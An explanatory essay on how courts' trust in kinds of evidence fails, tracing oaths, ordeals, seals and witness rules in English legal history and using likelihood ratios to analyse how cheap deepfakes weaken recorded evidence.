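# What happens to institutions when a trusted kind of evidence stops being trustworthy

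## Ways of proving a fact, and three ways a kind of proof fails

Courts spend much of their time on questions of fact, such as who signed a paper, who was in the yard or who owns a horse. Banks, insurers, employers and universities face similar questions. Because none of them can go back and watch the event, each keeps a proof regime, a set of methods it accepts for settling a disputed fact, with rules on how much each method counts. Over the past thousand years, European and American courts have relied on sworn supporters, ordeal by hot iron, wax seals, photographs, laboratory comparisons and computer accounts. Most of these have since lost some or all of their standing.

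A kind of evidence is a class of items that people believe partly because they belong to that class. A judge who had never met the scribe, for example, would believe a charter because it was sealed. This saves a great deal of work, but when people stop trusting the class, they doubt every item in it at once, including the genuine ones.

### A stolen horse

Suppose a bay mare disappears from Agnes's pasture, and a week later Agnes sees her in Ralph's stable. Agnes says Ralph stole the mare. Ralph says he bought her at market from a stranger. A man named Lefchild made the same defence in 1201, according to a Cornish court roll in the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Select Pleas of the Crown*. He had another man's boots in his house, and he told the king's judges that he had bought them in Bodmin market for twopence-halfpenny but did not know from whom.

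In tenth-century England, Agnes and Ralph would each have sworn an oath. The Kent Archaeological Society's *How the person must swear an oath, c.900 AD* gives formulas for this kind of dispute over livestock. Agnes swears that she accuses Ralph without malice or greed. Ralph swears that he had no part in the theft, by advice or by deed, and that he holds the animal just as the seller sold it to him. His oath-helpers, or compurgators, then swear in a single sentence that his oath is "pure and without falsehood", without claiming to have seen the facts. A witness to the sale swore a separate oath about what he had seen and heard himself, so people of the time knew the difference. According to Amon's *The Timeless Quest for Truth in a World of Doubt* (2020), a party could lose the case by leaving out a required word.

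Two and a half centuries later, Ralph might have faced an ordeal by water. An ordeal is a physical test, usually with hot iron or water, whose result people read as God's judgment on guilt or truthfulness. In 1166 Henry II ordered twelve men from each hundred (a local district) and four from each village to name suspected thieves, and he sent the suspects to the ordeal of water. The text, in the Ames Foundation's *The Assizes of Clarendon and Northampton*, has a clause that fits Ralph closely. A man who held stolen goods, had a bad name and could find nobody to answer for his title got no trial, while a man with the same goods and a better name went to the water. Officials tied him hand and foot and lowered him on a rope. He was innocent if he sank and guilty if he floated. Women more often faced the iron. For one burglary in the 1201 roll, the judges sent the men to the water and the only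 woman, Maud, to the iron. The accused carried the iron for nine feet, and the court inspected the hand after three nights in a sealed wrapping, as the Kent Archaeological Society's *Æthelstan’s Grately Code, c.926-c.930* explains.

If Ralph can produce a parchment with the seller's seal on it, the dispute shifts from his honesty to whether the seal is genuine. Under the rule in Glanvill, a late twelfth-century treatise (Ames Foundation translation), the buyer of an allegedly stolen thing had to either answer the theft charge himself or call the seller to stand behind the sale. A document identifying the seller was therefore useful. English law later added a public record of horse sales, the market toll-book, and a false entry in it could undo the sale. A law book in the Maryland State Archives reports a case from the thirtieth year of Elizabeth I (1587–88) in which a thief named Potter stole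 Gibbs's horse and sold it in open market to Bastel under the name Lyster, which the toll-book recorded. Two judges held that the false name made the sale void against Gibbs, even though the toll-book itself was genuine. Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is, so an authentic item can still contain false statements.

A fact can also be put to a jury. In 1220 a robber named William Smallwood accused Hugh the Large of hiding two stolen horses for eight days in return for six shillings, and offered to prove it by fighting. According to the roll in the Constitution Society's *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, Hugh asked instead for the neighbourhood's verdict on whether people held him to be trustworthy. Jurors at that time relied largely on what they already knew or had heard. A modern jury is supposed to know nothing about Ralph beforehand. It listens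 to Agnes, Ralph and perhaps a stallholder who remembers the sale, hears each side's lawyer question the other's witnesses, and decides whom to believe.

Finally, Agnes might have a camera on her gate. Its video shows a man leading the mare out at ten past two in the morning, and a laboratory examiner reports that a hair caught in the latch is Ralph's. The prosecutor who offers the video is its proponent, and Ralph, who contests it, is the opponent. The judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the court may consider the item, and the jurors decide its weight, which is how much it counts if admitted. Ralph may say that the video is a synthetic recording, or deepfake, meaning audio, image or video that a generative model has made or altered to seem like a real recording. The time stamp is a machine-generated record, because a program produced its content and no person stated it. A court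 may apply a presumption that the clock was working, accepting this as true until Ralph produces evidence against it. For the hair, the court will want its custody, the documented history of who held it between the latch and the laboratory.

### Proof that decides and evidence that someone weighs

When Ralph is put in the pond, a rule sets the result for each outcome, so nobody has to decide whether he is guilty. A completed oath with the required helpers works the same way, and so does a genuine seal, though on a narrower question. Jurors have to judge for themselves how far to trust the stallholder, because no rule settles it.

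The distinction is less clean than this makes it sound, because someone had to decide which suspects went to the ordeal and whether a burned hand was festering. Some arrangements also fell in between. Medieval church courts on the Continent treated two unimpeachable eyewitnesses as full proof of a serious crime. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) recounts that English treatise writers advised jurors to weigh conflicting oaths by number, leaning towards the side with more witnesses.

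When someone weighs evidence, the useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Agnes's mare had a white blaze, the mare in Ralph's stable has one, and so does one local horse in five. The mare in the stable is certain to have a blaze if she is Agnes's, and has a 0.2 probability of having one if she is some other horse. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. A juror who started at even odds that the mare was Agnes's should now put the odds at five to one, a probability of about 83 per cent. Few jurors do this sum, but losing trust in a kind of evidence amounts to lowering its ratio towards 1. At 1, the evidence doesn't change the juror's odds.

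The difference between the two systems matters most when a kind of proof fails. Jurors who learn that hair comparison is less reliable than they thought can give it less weight and still consider the video and the stallholder's testimony. A court that decides by ordeal and can no longer use it is left with an accused man in custody and no way to finish the case.

### Three ways to fail

The hair in the latch could fail as evidence in three separate ways. Someone who wanted Ralph in prison might have put it there. The hair might be genuine, but a microscope could never distinguish Ralph's hair from many other people's. Or the hair and the method might both be as good as they ever were, but the body that certified the laboratory has withdrawn its certificate.

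Planting a hair takes some effort, but a kind of evidence gets into difficulty when it becomes easy to fake, as has happened with written documents and now with recordings. The quantity to watch is the base rate of forgery, the share of items of a given kind in a given setting that are fake. Diamantis and colleagues imagine fakes that cost nothing to make and match genuine media in every respect. They think it would then be rational to distrust nearly all recordings offered without supporting evidence in a courtroom, where the parties have every reason to deceive. People would doubt genuine recordings too. The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains by calling a genuine recording fake, because fakes are known to exist. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake.

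When a kind of evidence becomes easy to fake, the remedy is to attach something that is hard for a forger to copy. This might be a duplicate in someone else's hands, an entry in a public register, good custody, or a provenance record, which is information attached to a file, often cryptographically signed, that identifies the device or program that made it and any later changes. Old cases mostly survive this sort of failure. A video that the police logged in 2005 is as reliable now as it was then, whatever software can do today, but a video that first turns up today with a 2005 date could be a recent fake.

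A method can be unsound even when everyone using it is honest. Examiners matched hairs, bite marks and the lead in bullets in good faith, and juries believed them, before anyone had properly measured how often such matches were wrong. Better custody does not help, because a laboratory can have the right hair and still reach a worthless conclusion. The remedy is to test the method on samples whose origin the testers already know, count the errors, and then limit the method or drop it. Unsoundness also has much worse consequences for finished cases, because the method was equally weak throughout its use and every conviction that relied on it is open to question.

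Trial by ordeal failed in a different way. When the Church withdrew its support in 1215, the tests by hot iron and water stayed the same, but they lost the authority that had given their results meaning. Neither testing the iron nor guarding against cheating could have restored it. A court in this position quickly needs another authority that people will accept or another method altogether. Earlier verdicts can stand if the only change is that somebody stopped vouching for the method.

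Real cases are seldom this tidy. Henry II seems to have doubted the ordeal before the Church did. His rules of 1166 banished men who had passed the ordeal by water if their neighbours spoke badly enough of them, a rule he would hardly have needed if he fully trusted the result. A seal depends both on being hard to copy and on the authority behind it, and either can fail. In Britain's Horizon scandal, the Post Office vouched for unsound computer accounts, and a legal presumption favoured them.

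A proposed remedy may therefore work for one kind of failure and not another. Diamantis and colleagues argue that courts can treat synthetic recordings much as they have long treated lying witnesses, by letting each side probe the item and put its context before the jury. That is a reasonable answer to faking, at least where there is context, such as Ralph's phone records or the stranger who sold him the mare. It would help much less with the hair evidence, because cross-examining the examiner cannot produce an error rate that nobody has measured.

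### The cases in order of date

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 900 | English livestock disputes turn on set oaths and oath-helpers |
| 1166 | Henry II sends suspected thieves to the ordeal of water |
| 1215 | The Fourth Lateran Council ends the Church's support for ordeals |
| By the 1300s | English judges enforce covenants, a class of formal agreement, only if they are in writing and under seal |
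| 1833 | Parliament abolishes the last use of oath-helpers in the English common-law courts |
| From the 1840s | British and American legislatures begin to let interested parties testify |
| 1860s–1880s | Courts take up photographs while studios are already selling doctored ones |
| 1999–2024 | The Post Office prosecutes branch managers on Horizon's figures, and Parliament later quashes convictions |
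| 2005–2009 | The FBI gives up comparing the lead in bullets, and a US National Research Council report criticises most forensic matching |
| 2017 | Face-swapped videos made with deep learning appear on Reddit |

These cases come mostly from English, American and western European law, where records and English-language scholarship are most plentiful. Even there, the early evidence is patchy. Richardson and Sayles argued that the surviving texts of Henry II's assizes were private compilations, not official records, though most scholars disagree. Diamantis and colleagues call the evidence for trial practice in the centuries after 1215 sparse. Law codes also record what rulers ordered, which villages did not always follow. Chinese, Islamic and Indian courts had their own systems of proof, with different ideas about oaths, documents and witnesses, so a pattern found in English courts may not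 hold for them.

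## Why a kind of evidence is believed: the cost of faking and how common fakes are

Agnes's gate video is strong evidence that Ralph led out the mare because such a video would rarely exist if he hadn't. Its strength depends on how rarely that happens, and the rate can change while the camera and the video stay the same.

Suppose that, before seeing the video, a juror puts the odds that Ralph took the mare at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. If he took her, the camera had a 90 per cent chance of catching him, allowing for fog and flat batteries. If he did not, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a video that seems to show him, because a stranger looked like him or somebody doctored the file. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900. After seeing the video, the juror multiplies the odds by 900 and gets 225 to 1, a probability of about 99.6 per cent.

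Then new software lets anyone with a grudge against Ralph make such a video in a few minutes, and the 0.1 per cent rises to, say, 10 per cent. The ratio drops to 9, the odds to 9 to 4, and the probability to about 69 per cent. A jury that has to be sure of guilt should not convict on the video alone, even if it is genuine.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 disputes like this one, Ralph is guilty in 200, and the camera catches him in 180 of those. In the 800 where he is innocent, the old technology would produce about one false video, and the new software produces 80. With the new software, juries see 260 videos, of which 31 per cent are false. In a town where accusers are right half the time, the same software would give 450 genuine videos and 50 false ones, so 10 per cent would be false. The share of videos that are fake therefore depends on how often people make false claims,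 as well as on how easily they can fake evidence for them.

Agnes might also have a recording from a doorbell camera across the lane. If it is as good as the first, the juror multiplies the odds by 9 again, which brings them to 81 to 4, or back to about 95 per cent. The second multiplication is valid only if the two records are independent, which here means that if Ralph is innocent, one false video doesn't make another more likely. A forger who makes both videos breaks that independence. If someone who has faked the gate video also fakes the doorbell video nine times in ten, the second record is as likely if Ralph is innocent as if he is guilty. Its ratio is then 1, and the juror stays at 69 per cent. If the forger fakes the second video only half the time, the ratio is 1.8 and the juror reaches 80 per cent.

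In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the hundred-odd reporters and cameras present had captured it, and journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that had. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the videos settled the matter because nobody could then fake convincing video overnight. Once people can, a second recording that appears only after someone asks for it is much weaker evidence. The best second recording comes from a person with no stake in the case, on a device that whoever supplied the first recording could not reach.

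### The forger's calculation

Whether the second figure is 0.1 per cent or 10 depends on how many people find forgery worth their while. Write G for what a forger gains if the fake works, C for the cost of making it, d for the chance of getting caught, and P for the penalty. Forgery pays when

(1 − d) × G > C + d × P

Say Ralph wants a fake video of himself buying the mare at market. It would win him £10,000 if he isn't caught, and a conviction for forgery would cost him the equivalent of £50,000. If a convincing video costs £20,000 to make, he loses money even with no risk of getting caught. If it costs £20 and he has a one in ten chance of getting caught, his expected winnings are £9,000. Subtracting £20 for the video and £5,000 for the risk of conviction leaves him £3,980 ahead. He breaks even when the chance of getting caught is about one in six, and at one in five he expects to lose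 £2,020.

When a fake costs almost nothing to make, the only remaining deterrents are the chance of detection, the penalty and the forger's own scruples. Scruples matter a good deal and are probably the main reason the second figure is not far higher than 10 per cent. A heavier penalty does little if hardly anyone gets caught. If one fake in a hundred comes to light, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing nearly a million pounds to deter Ralph from a £10,000 fraud. If the file itself contains no trace of forgery, the limiting case Diamantis and colleagues consider, detection depends on evidence from outside the file. For example, the stallholder may have been in another town that day, or the friend who made the video may talk.

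Cheaper tools also change who forges. A company facing a claim for millions could always have paid a studio £20,000 for a fake, but that price was prohibitive for someone in a small dispute over a horse, a deposit or a dented car.

Counterfeit money is a useful comparison because researchers have estimated how common it is. A Federal Reserve paper, *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025), puts the fakes at no more than one note in 40,000 within the United States, and probably nearer one in 80,000. An estimate from 2005 data was one in 10,000. Yet a bad counterfeit is cheap to make. Nearly 90 per cent of fake notes of $20 and under are lower-quality ones, which are typically made on inkjet printers or copiers and pass only when the person taking them hardly looks. A good counterfeit needs presses, inks and the right paper. The counterfeiter then has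 to spend the notes in more and more places, because a shop that has taken one bad batch becomes wary of whoever brought it.

A litigant with a fake video has an easier time than a counterfeiter. He has to fool only one audience, once, and he stands to win the whole value of the case, while a counterfeiter gets only twenty dollars for each fake twenty. Jurors also have nothing like a watermark to check, unless the camera's maker has built one in.

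Judson adds that the few economists who have modelled counterfeiting find only two stable long-run outcomes, very little counterfeiting or a great deal of it. If recordings behave the same way, trust in them could collapse quite suddenly after years of small falls in the cost of faking them. That is a guess, since in one of those models the outcome depends on how much the issuer spends on making its notes hard to copy, and video has no issuer.

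### Rare in general, common in a dispute

People forge recordings when they have something to gain, so the share of fakes among all recordings is a poor guide to the share among disputed ones. In an invented example, a county's residents hold a million videos, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, were made to deceive. Most genuine videos matter to nobody, and perhaps one in 10,000 of them ends up in a dispute, which makes about 100. People make fakes in order to use them, so half of the fakes end up in a dispute, which makes 50. A third of the disputed videos are then fake. A judge who reasons from the videos on her own phone will therefore underestimate how many of the disputed videos she sees are fake.

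National or worldwide totals mislead for a similar reason. Rini cites a count by the security firm Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96 per cent of them pornographic. Those videos seriously harm the women in them, but the count is almost no help to a court judging footage from a gate camera. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) compares a video of a politician uttering a slur with one of the same politician uttering a platitude. The two are equally easy to fake, but the first deserves more suspicion because far more people would want to fake it.

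The liar's dividend pushes the share of fakes among disputed videos back down. If parties in the imaginary county learn that it is worth claiming a genuine video is fake, and challenge 1,000 genuine videos instead of 100, the same 50 fakes make up less than 5 per cent of the disputed ones. An objection is then much weaker evidence that a video is fake than before.

### Cheng's base rates

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, bases a general account of authentication on this idea. Cheng, who teaches evidence law at Vanderbilt, supposes that jurors start with an unspoken estimate of how often items of a given kind are genuine. That estimate depends on how common forgeries are, which depends partly on how hard the items are to forge.

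People take banknotes on trust because counterfeits are rare. Counterfeits are rare because security features make them expensive to produce, and because the government works to catch counterfeiters and punishes them. By contrast, anyone can lie, so a sensible listener asks what the speaker stands to gain and looks for support elsewhere.

Cheng's third comparison is between handwriting and type. Today a handwritten note is better evidence of who wrote it than a computer printout, since anybody can produce a printout. The reverse was probably true when printing a booklet or letterhead required expensive equipment. Cheap colour printing changed this, although handwriting was no harder to forge than before.

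Cheng thinks video and audio are now going through the same change. If anyone can make a passable fake without skill, jurors will trust recordings less, and will believe a recording about as much as they believe the witness who vouches for it. Cheng concludes that courts need no new rules for deepfakes. He also allows for milder outcomes, in which detection keeps pace or phones add cryptographic markers to their pictures, though people might then trust unmarked pictures less.

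The account is persuasive about where trust comes from, but weaker on whether jurors' estimates will follow the facts. Jurors who still treat a video as worth 900 when it is worth 9 will feel 99.6 per cent sure and be wrong about three times in ten. Cheng accepts that this may happen for a while, and compares it with jurors' overrating of eyewitnesses. But that comparison weakens his case, because eyewitness testimony is about as old as trials and, by his own account, laypeople still overrate it. Jurors can overrate a kind of evidence for a very long time if nobody tells them, case by case, how often it was wrong. The better argument for Cheng's view is that jurors only need to learn that fakes are common, which they can do from news reports. They don't need to learn to spot fakes, which research he cites shows they do badly.

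### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini is concerned with more than courtrooms. She calls recordings an epistemic backstop, meaning a check on what people tell one another. Sometimes a recording checks a claim directly. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her, and he denied it until she released a recording. He then said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard it through his own body, but he soon had to resign.

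Rini thinks the check more often works without anyone playing a tape, because people who know that a camera may have been running are more careful about what they claim. In 2017 Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, and a month later admitted that he had none. Many observers found Comey more credible as a result, since he could not have known that no tape existed and so had a strong reason to tell the truth.

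A liar makes the same kind of calculation as a forger, weighing the gain against the chance that a recording exists and that people will believe it. Fakes that are easy to make reduce the chance of belief. Rini expects a series of public rows over whether some damaging recording is real, after which people will distrust recordings by reflex and lie more freely. The arithmetic supports the prediction of public rows. If the audience starts at odds of 1 to 4 that an accusation is true, and the recording has a likelihood ratio of 900, a denial like Fukuda's is hopeless. At a ratio of 9, the audience is only 69 per cent sure, and an official might reckon that he can survive that.

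Rini goes too far in saying that recordings would become like testimony, only as good as the reputation of whoever made them, and could then no longer correct testimony. A ratio of 9 still changes people's beliefs considerably, and two honest witnesses who have never met can correct a third without any recording. Rini also imagines Richard Nixon dismissing the 1972 "smoking gun" tape as the work of voice-cloning software. But the tape came from Nixon's own machine in his own office, and he handed it over only after long legal resistance. Few forgers could have arranged that, so the tape's ratio would have stayed high even if the software had been on sale.

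The strongest part of her case concerns the independence of photographs and video as evidence. She gives four reasons why decades of Photoshop did not do the damage she predicts, and the most interesting is that people could check photographs against video. When a picture circulated in 2019 that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for the video, which showed something only slightly less odd. A weak photograph backed by an independent video is still good evidence. If the same person can now make both on request, the video no longer supports the photograph.

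Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the damage as a loss of information. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis 2020) uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, which Harris explains through Fallis's example of two snakes. The coral snake is venomous and has bright bands, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same bands. Where both live, a predator learns less from the bands, because the information they carry depends on how probable they are on a venomous snake compared with a harmless one. This comparison is the likelihood ratio, and it applies to videos in the same way.

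In an interview for Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that once fakes are cheap and easy, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". Taken strictly, this would require false videos to turn up about as often as false drawings. That could happen in some settings, but not just because fakes are cheap. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply to Fallis that deepfakes may well increase false positives and still do negligible harm. They are right about small increases. If the chance of a false video doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the juror's confidence in Ralph's case falls from 99.6 to 99.1 per cent. The disagreement is about the size of the increase, which will differ between a holiday video and a video used in a dispute over a will.

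Harris also asks whether the harm comes from fakes that exist or from people's ability to make them. He imagines a political party that is about to fake a video of an opponent using a slur, but drops the plan when a genuine one surfaces. No fake exists, yet the genuine video is weaker evidence than it looks, because a video would have appeared even if the politician had never used the slur. The likelihood ratio already accounts for this, since its second figure is the chance of seeing such a video if the claim were false. The ability to make fakes weakens evidence to the extent that someone would have used it.

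### What happened when everybody faked

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini and Fallis both exaggerate, Rini much more, and answers them with the history of photography. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert hired actors, photographed them posing, stuck the heads of real communards onto the actors' bodies and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's crimes. Sixty years later a historian still mistook them for photographs of staged events. American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s routinely touched up their pictures, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes".

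In a shorter version, Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote treats those newspapers as the nearest thing to a test of Rini's view. If Rini were right, American readers should have come to distrust newspaper photographs in general and to rely only on photographers they had reason to trust. Instead, according to the historian Andie Tucher, press photographers argued among themselves about faking, made "faker" an insult, and built a profession around not faking pictures. Habgood-Coote infers that trust in a picture was always trust in the people who make and publish pictures, some of whom have always cheated, and that deepfakes therefore make an imperfect practice somewhat worse.

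The history shows that a high rate of fakery need not be permanent. It is weaker evidence about readers' trust, because it records what photographers did, and what readers believed has to be inferred. A professional ban on faking also raises the penalty most for people who have a career to lose and will be submitting pictures for years. Ralph has no such career. He will go to court over a horse once in his life, and other photographers' contempt means nothing to him. So the precedent is encouraging for newspapers, and perhaps for police forces and insurers' own investigators, but much less so for evidence from the parties themselves. Habgood-Coote also emphasized how clumsy deepfakes were, but that was a fact about the software of 2022.

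### When jurors start from different places

Cheng worries about people whom jurors distrust before seeing any evidence. Suppose two men each say that a police officer beat them, and each has a phone video. Jurors give the first man even odds of telling the truth, but give the second odds of 1 to 19 because of who he is. With a ratio of 900, the videos leave them 99.9 per cent sure of the first man's account and almost 98 per cent sure of the second's. With a ratio of 9, they end up 90 per cent and 32 per cent sure. If they also think the second man is the type who would fake a video, and put the chance of a false one at 30 per cent, the ratio in his case is 3 and they end up about 14 per cent sure.

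Rini makes a similar point in a note: phone videos of police violence against Black Americans sometimes let people confront a public that would not have taken their word. This makes Cheng's expectation that courts will fall back on vouching witnesses look less reassuring, since the decision would again depend on whether jurors believe a person, which is where distrust does the most harm. Cheng also sees that jurors who distrust doctors or scientists will misjudge cases that need them, and that in a polarised country two jurors may judge the same item so differently that they cannot agree on any source. He thinks the rules of evidence can do very little about that. But when the record was hard to fake, the two men with phone videos ended within about two points of each other, so keeping some records hard to fake helps the distrusted man most.

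## Oaths: from sworn supporters to cross-examination

Oath-helpers made it harder to deny a debt falsely, because the defendant had to find eleven neighbours who would swear to his word at the risk of their souls and good names. This worked at least while they really were his neighbours. Lawyers called the procedure wager of law. It stayed legal in England until 1833, although by then creditors had been avoiding it for more than two centuries.

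### Making one's law

William Blackstone's *Commentaries* (1768) describes how a man sued by Richard Jones for ten pounds could clear himself by oath. The defendant denies the debt and finds sureties to guarantee that he will return on a fixed day to make his law. On that day he stands at the end of the bar with eleven neighbours, and the judges warn him of the danger of a false oath. If he persists, he swears that he does not owe Jones ten pounds, nor any penny of it, in the way Jones has claimed. Each of the eleven then swears that he believes in his conscience that the defendant is telling the truth. The defendant goes free, and Jones can never sue him for that debt again.

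Blackstone thought it right that the defendant and eleven helpers made twelve, because a successful oath counted for as much as a jury's verdict. Smaller courts accepted fewer helpers. In 1253 Henry Houhil complained to the merchant guild of Leicester that John Dodeman was keeping seven ells (a little over seven yards) of black cloth from him. According to the guild roll in ORB's *Examples of defence through wager of law*, Dodeman denied it in December and swore his oath in February with two helpers. Houhil lost and owed a penalty for complaining.

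A wrong word from a helper also lost the case, according to a nineteenth-century history quoted in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (2003). An honest man could therefore lose ten pounds because a nervous neighbour misspoke. *Perjury, Wager of Law, and Debt in the Elizabethan Star Chamber* (Williams, 2019) describes the same strictness at Westminster three hundred years after Dodeman.

Judges allowed the procedure only for things that two people might have settled in private, such as a debt by word of mouth or goods that somebody was withholding. A debtor who had signed a bond could not use it, because he would have had the bond cancelled when he paid. Nor could a prisoner whose gaoler sued him for the cost of his food. Blackstone explained that a gaoler has to feed his prisoners, whereas someone who gives credit by choice has already vouched for the borrower's character, and so had little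 reason to object if the court also trusted the borrower's word.

### Neighbours with something to lose

This made some sense where people knew one another. Amon describes a widespread belief that anyone who swore falsely on a relic would fall senseless on the spot. A person who had sworn a false oath also could not act as a helper afterwards.

Five years after Dodeman's case, William Sturdy accused John Folebarbe of refusing him a share in a sale of fish. Folebarbe denied it word for word, went out, came back and sat down between two men who might help him. Then he gave up and pledged a cask of ale. ORB's commentary suggests that he or one of the others may have been reluctant to swear falsely. If so, the prospect of the oath made him give up before anyone had sworn it.

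People without friends did badly. In a case among the Ames Foundation's teaching materials, a creditor named Gilbert sued Walter and William, who denied everything but could not find anyone to stand surety for them. They never got as far as looking for oath-helpers, and the court gave judgment for Gilbert regardless of whether they owed him anything.

The value of a completed oath as evidence depended on how many liars failed to complete one. If nine honest defendants in ten could find their helpers, and only three dishonest ones in ten, honest defendants were three times as likely to succeed, a likelihood ratio of 3. Real figures are scarce, but Amon reports an estimate that as many as three quarters of those who went through the procedure in church courts cleared their names. If half of them were guilty, the innocent could account for only 50 of every 75 successes, so at least half of the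 guilty also succeeded and the ratio was 2 at best. If only a quarter were guilty, the same estimate would fit a perfect test, but nobody knows which share is closer to the truth.

### Oath-helpers for hire

The royal courts at Westminster heard cases from all over England, and few defendants would have brought eleven neighbours to London over ten pounds. By the 1620s, Williams reports, an officer of the court would supply the helpers. A pamphlet of 1597 called such men Knights of the Post and accused them of bearing false witness for anyone who hired them. They swore the same words as real neighbours, but a defendant could hire them whether or not he owed the money, so the likelihood ratio of a completed oath was now close to 1.

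For a dishonest debtor, a false oath was very profitable, since it cost a fee for hiring sworn supporters and wiped out the whole debt. In 1587 judges removed the legal penalty as well. A defendant who had sworn an oath in a debt case was prosecuted for perjury in the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, which held that it could not try him. Lord Chancellor Hatton, who presided, seems to have been surprised and asked whether the oath really discharged the man. The judges told him that it did.

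One of the judges, Roger Manwood, said that the creditor had only himself to blame, because he could have sued in a form that led to a jury and it was his "folly" not to. The judges also reasoned that a successful oath was as strong as a trial, which probably meant that the people who swore it deserved the same protection from prosecution as jurors. The flaw, Williams points out, is that jurors had that protection because the loser had another remedy against a false verdict, a process called attaint, while a creditor who lost to a false oath had none.

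That left only shame and the judges' own questioning as checks on false oaths. Some debtors would not use the procedure because it looked like a dishonest way to avoid paying. Judges also questioned defendants informally before letting them swear, and warned some that they could not do so honestly. No rule required these questions, and the judges who asked them evidently wanted more than a perfect recitation.

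### Slade's grain and the way round

Manwood had in mind the form called assumpsit, Latin for "he undertook". The creditor claimed damages for a broken promise instead of claiming the debt itself, and the defendant had to face a jury. The court of King's Bench accepted such claims for ordinary debts, but the court of Common Pleas resisted them. In the 1590s a creditor who chose assumpsit had to hope that the judge who came to his county would accept the claim.

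According to the summary in *Law, Liberty and Parliament*, John Slade sold Humphrey Morley the grain growing on eight acres for £16, and Morley did not pay. The jury found that Morley had agreed to buy the grain but had made no promise apart from the bargain itself. In 1602 the judges held that agreeing to buy was also a promise to pay, and most creditors could then choose trial by jury.

Edward Coke, for Slade, argued that men's consciences had grown so lax that private advantage led them into perjury. Francis Bacon, for Morley, replied that wager of law produced less perjury than jury trials did, since only the defendant lied. That count favored his client by assuming that the eleven hired helpers swore honestly. But he had a point about juries, since a creditor could hire lying witnesses as easily as a debtor could hire helpers. Partly for that reason, Parliament later passed the Statute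 of Frauds (1677), which required certain agreements to be in writing. *New Light on Slade's Case* (Baker, 1971) rejects historians' long-held assumption that Coke's printed report contained nearly everything there was to know about the case. Coke wrote the report after arguing for the winner, so his account of spreading perjury should be treated with some caution.

Owners of goods avoided the defendant's oath in a similar way. If Agnes had sued Ralph for the return of her mare, he could have offered his oath. She would have done better to sue for the mare's value in trover, an action that went to a jury.

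After Slade's Case in 1602, wager of law was still available to any defendant whose creditor sued in the old form. When Parliament created a new money penalty, it usually added a clause ruling out wager of law so that offenders could not swear their way out of paying. Blackstone called the procedure "quite out of use" but still in force. Parliament did not abolish it until 1833. The delay did little harm to creditors with good lawyers, who knew which action to bring.

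### Half a dozen oaths for a pound of tea

Government offices weakened the oath by overusing it. Merchants and ships' captains swore to their cargoes at the custom house, and minor officials swore to do their jobs. The clergyman William Paley complained in 1785 that a pound of tea could not get from the ship to the customer without at least half a dozen oaths. Clerks rushed through the words, hardly anyone checked whether the sworn statements were true, and "custom-house oath" became a byword for an oath that nobody meant. Honest importers were at a disadvantage because they paid duty on goods that their competitors swore they did not have.

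The Statutory Declarations Act 1835 replaced many of these oaths with a written declaration, in which the signer "solemnly and sincerely" declares that something is true. Knowingly making a false declaration was a crime, so the threat of prosecution remained without the appeal to God. The Act allowed the Treasury to make the change in the customs, the excise and other departments, and it stopped magistrates from taking oaths on matters outside their jurisdiction. Courts kept the oath for witnesses. The reformers hoped that people would take the remaining oaths more seriously, but nobody measured whether witnesses became more truthful.

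### Witnesses the courts refused to swear

Long before 1835, judges had also tried to prevent false oaths by barring testimony from the people most likely to swear them. Blackstone names two such classes, the infamous (people with certain criminal convictions) and the interested (anyone who stood to gain or lose by the result). No one could testify in his own case. Husbands and wives could not testify for or against each other, with few exceptions, and an accused person could tell his story, but not under oath.

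If Agnes had sued Ralph for the mare's value in 1780, the jurors would have heard from the stallholder but from neither Agnes nor Ralph, who knew most about it. The rule kept out the people with the strongest reason to lie, but also everything true they might have said. A shopkeeper who sold goods with no outsider present had no witness, so judges made an exception for his servant. The servant could swear that he had delivered the goods, though the lawyer Edward Christian remarked in his notes to Blackstone that the servant might have stolen them himself. Some exclusions had nothing to do with a stake in the case. A Virginia statute of the 1790s stopped Black and Native American people from testifying except in cases against or between themselves, so a white man could safely rob or beat them if no other white person saw it.

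By the 1780s Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, was saying that courts preferred, where precedent allowed, to hear a doubtful witness and consider the objection when judging his credibility. Jeremy Bentham then spent years attacking the rules excluding witnesses because they kept evidence out of court. Parliament removed these rules piecemeal, starting with those on the accused's own witnesses.

| Year | Who could now give sworn evidence in England |
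|---|---|
| 1696 | Witnesses for people accused of treason |
| 1702 | Witnesses for people accused of felony |
| 1843 | People with criminal convictions, and people with a stake in the result other than the parties |
| 1846 | The parties themselves, in the new county courts for small claims |
| 1851 | The parties in most other civil cases |
| 1853 | Husbands and wives of the parties in civil cases |
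| 1898 | The accused, and the accused's husband or wife as a defence witness, in all criminal cases |

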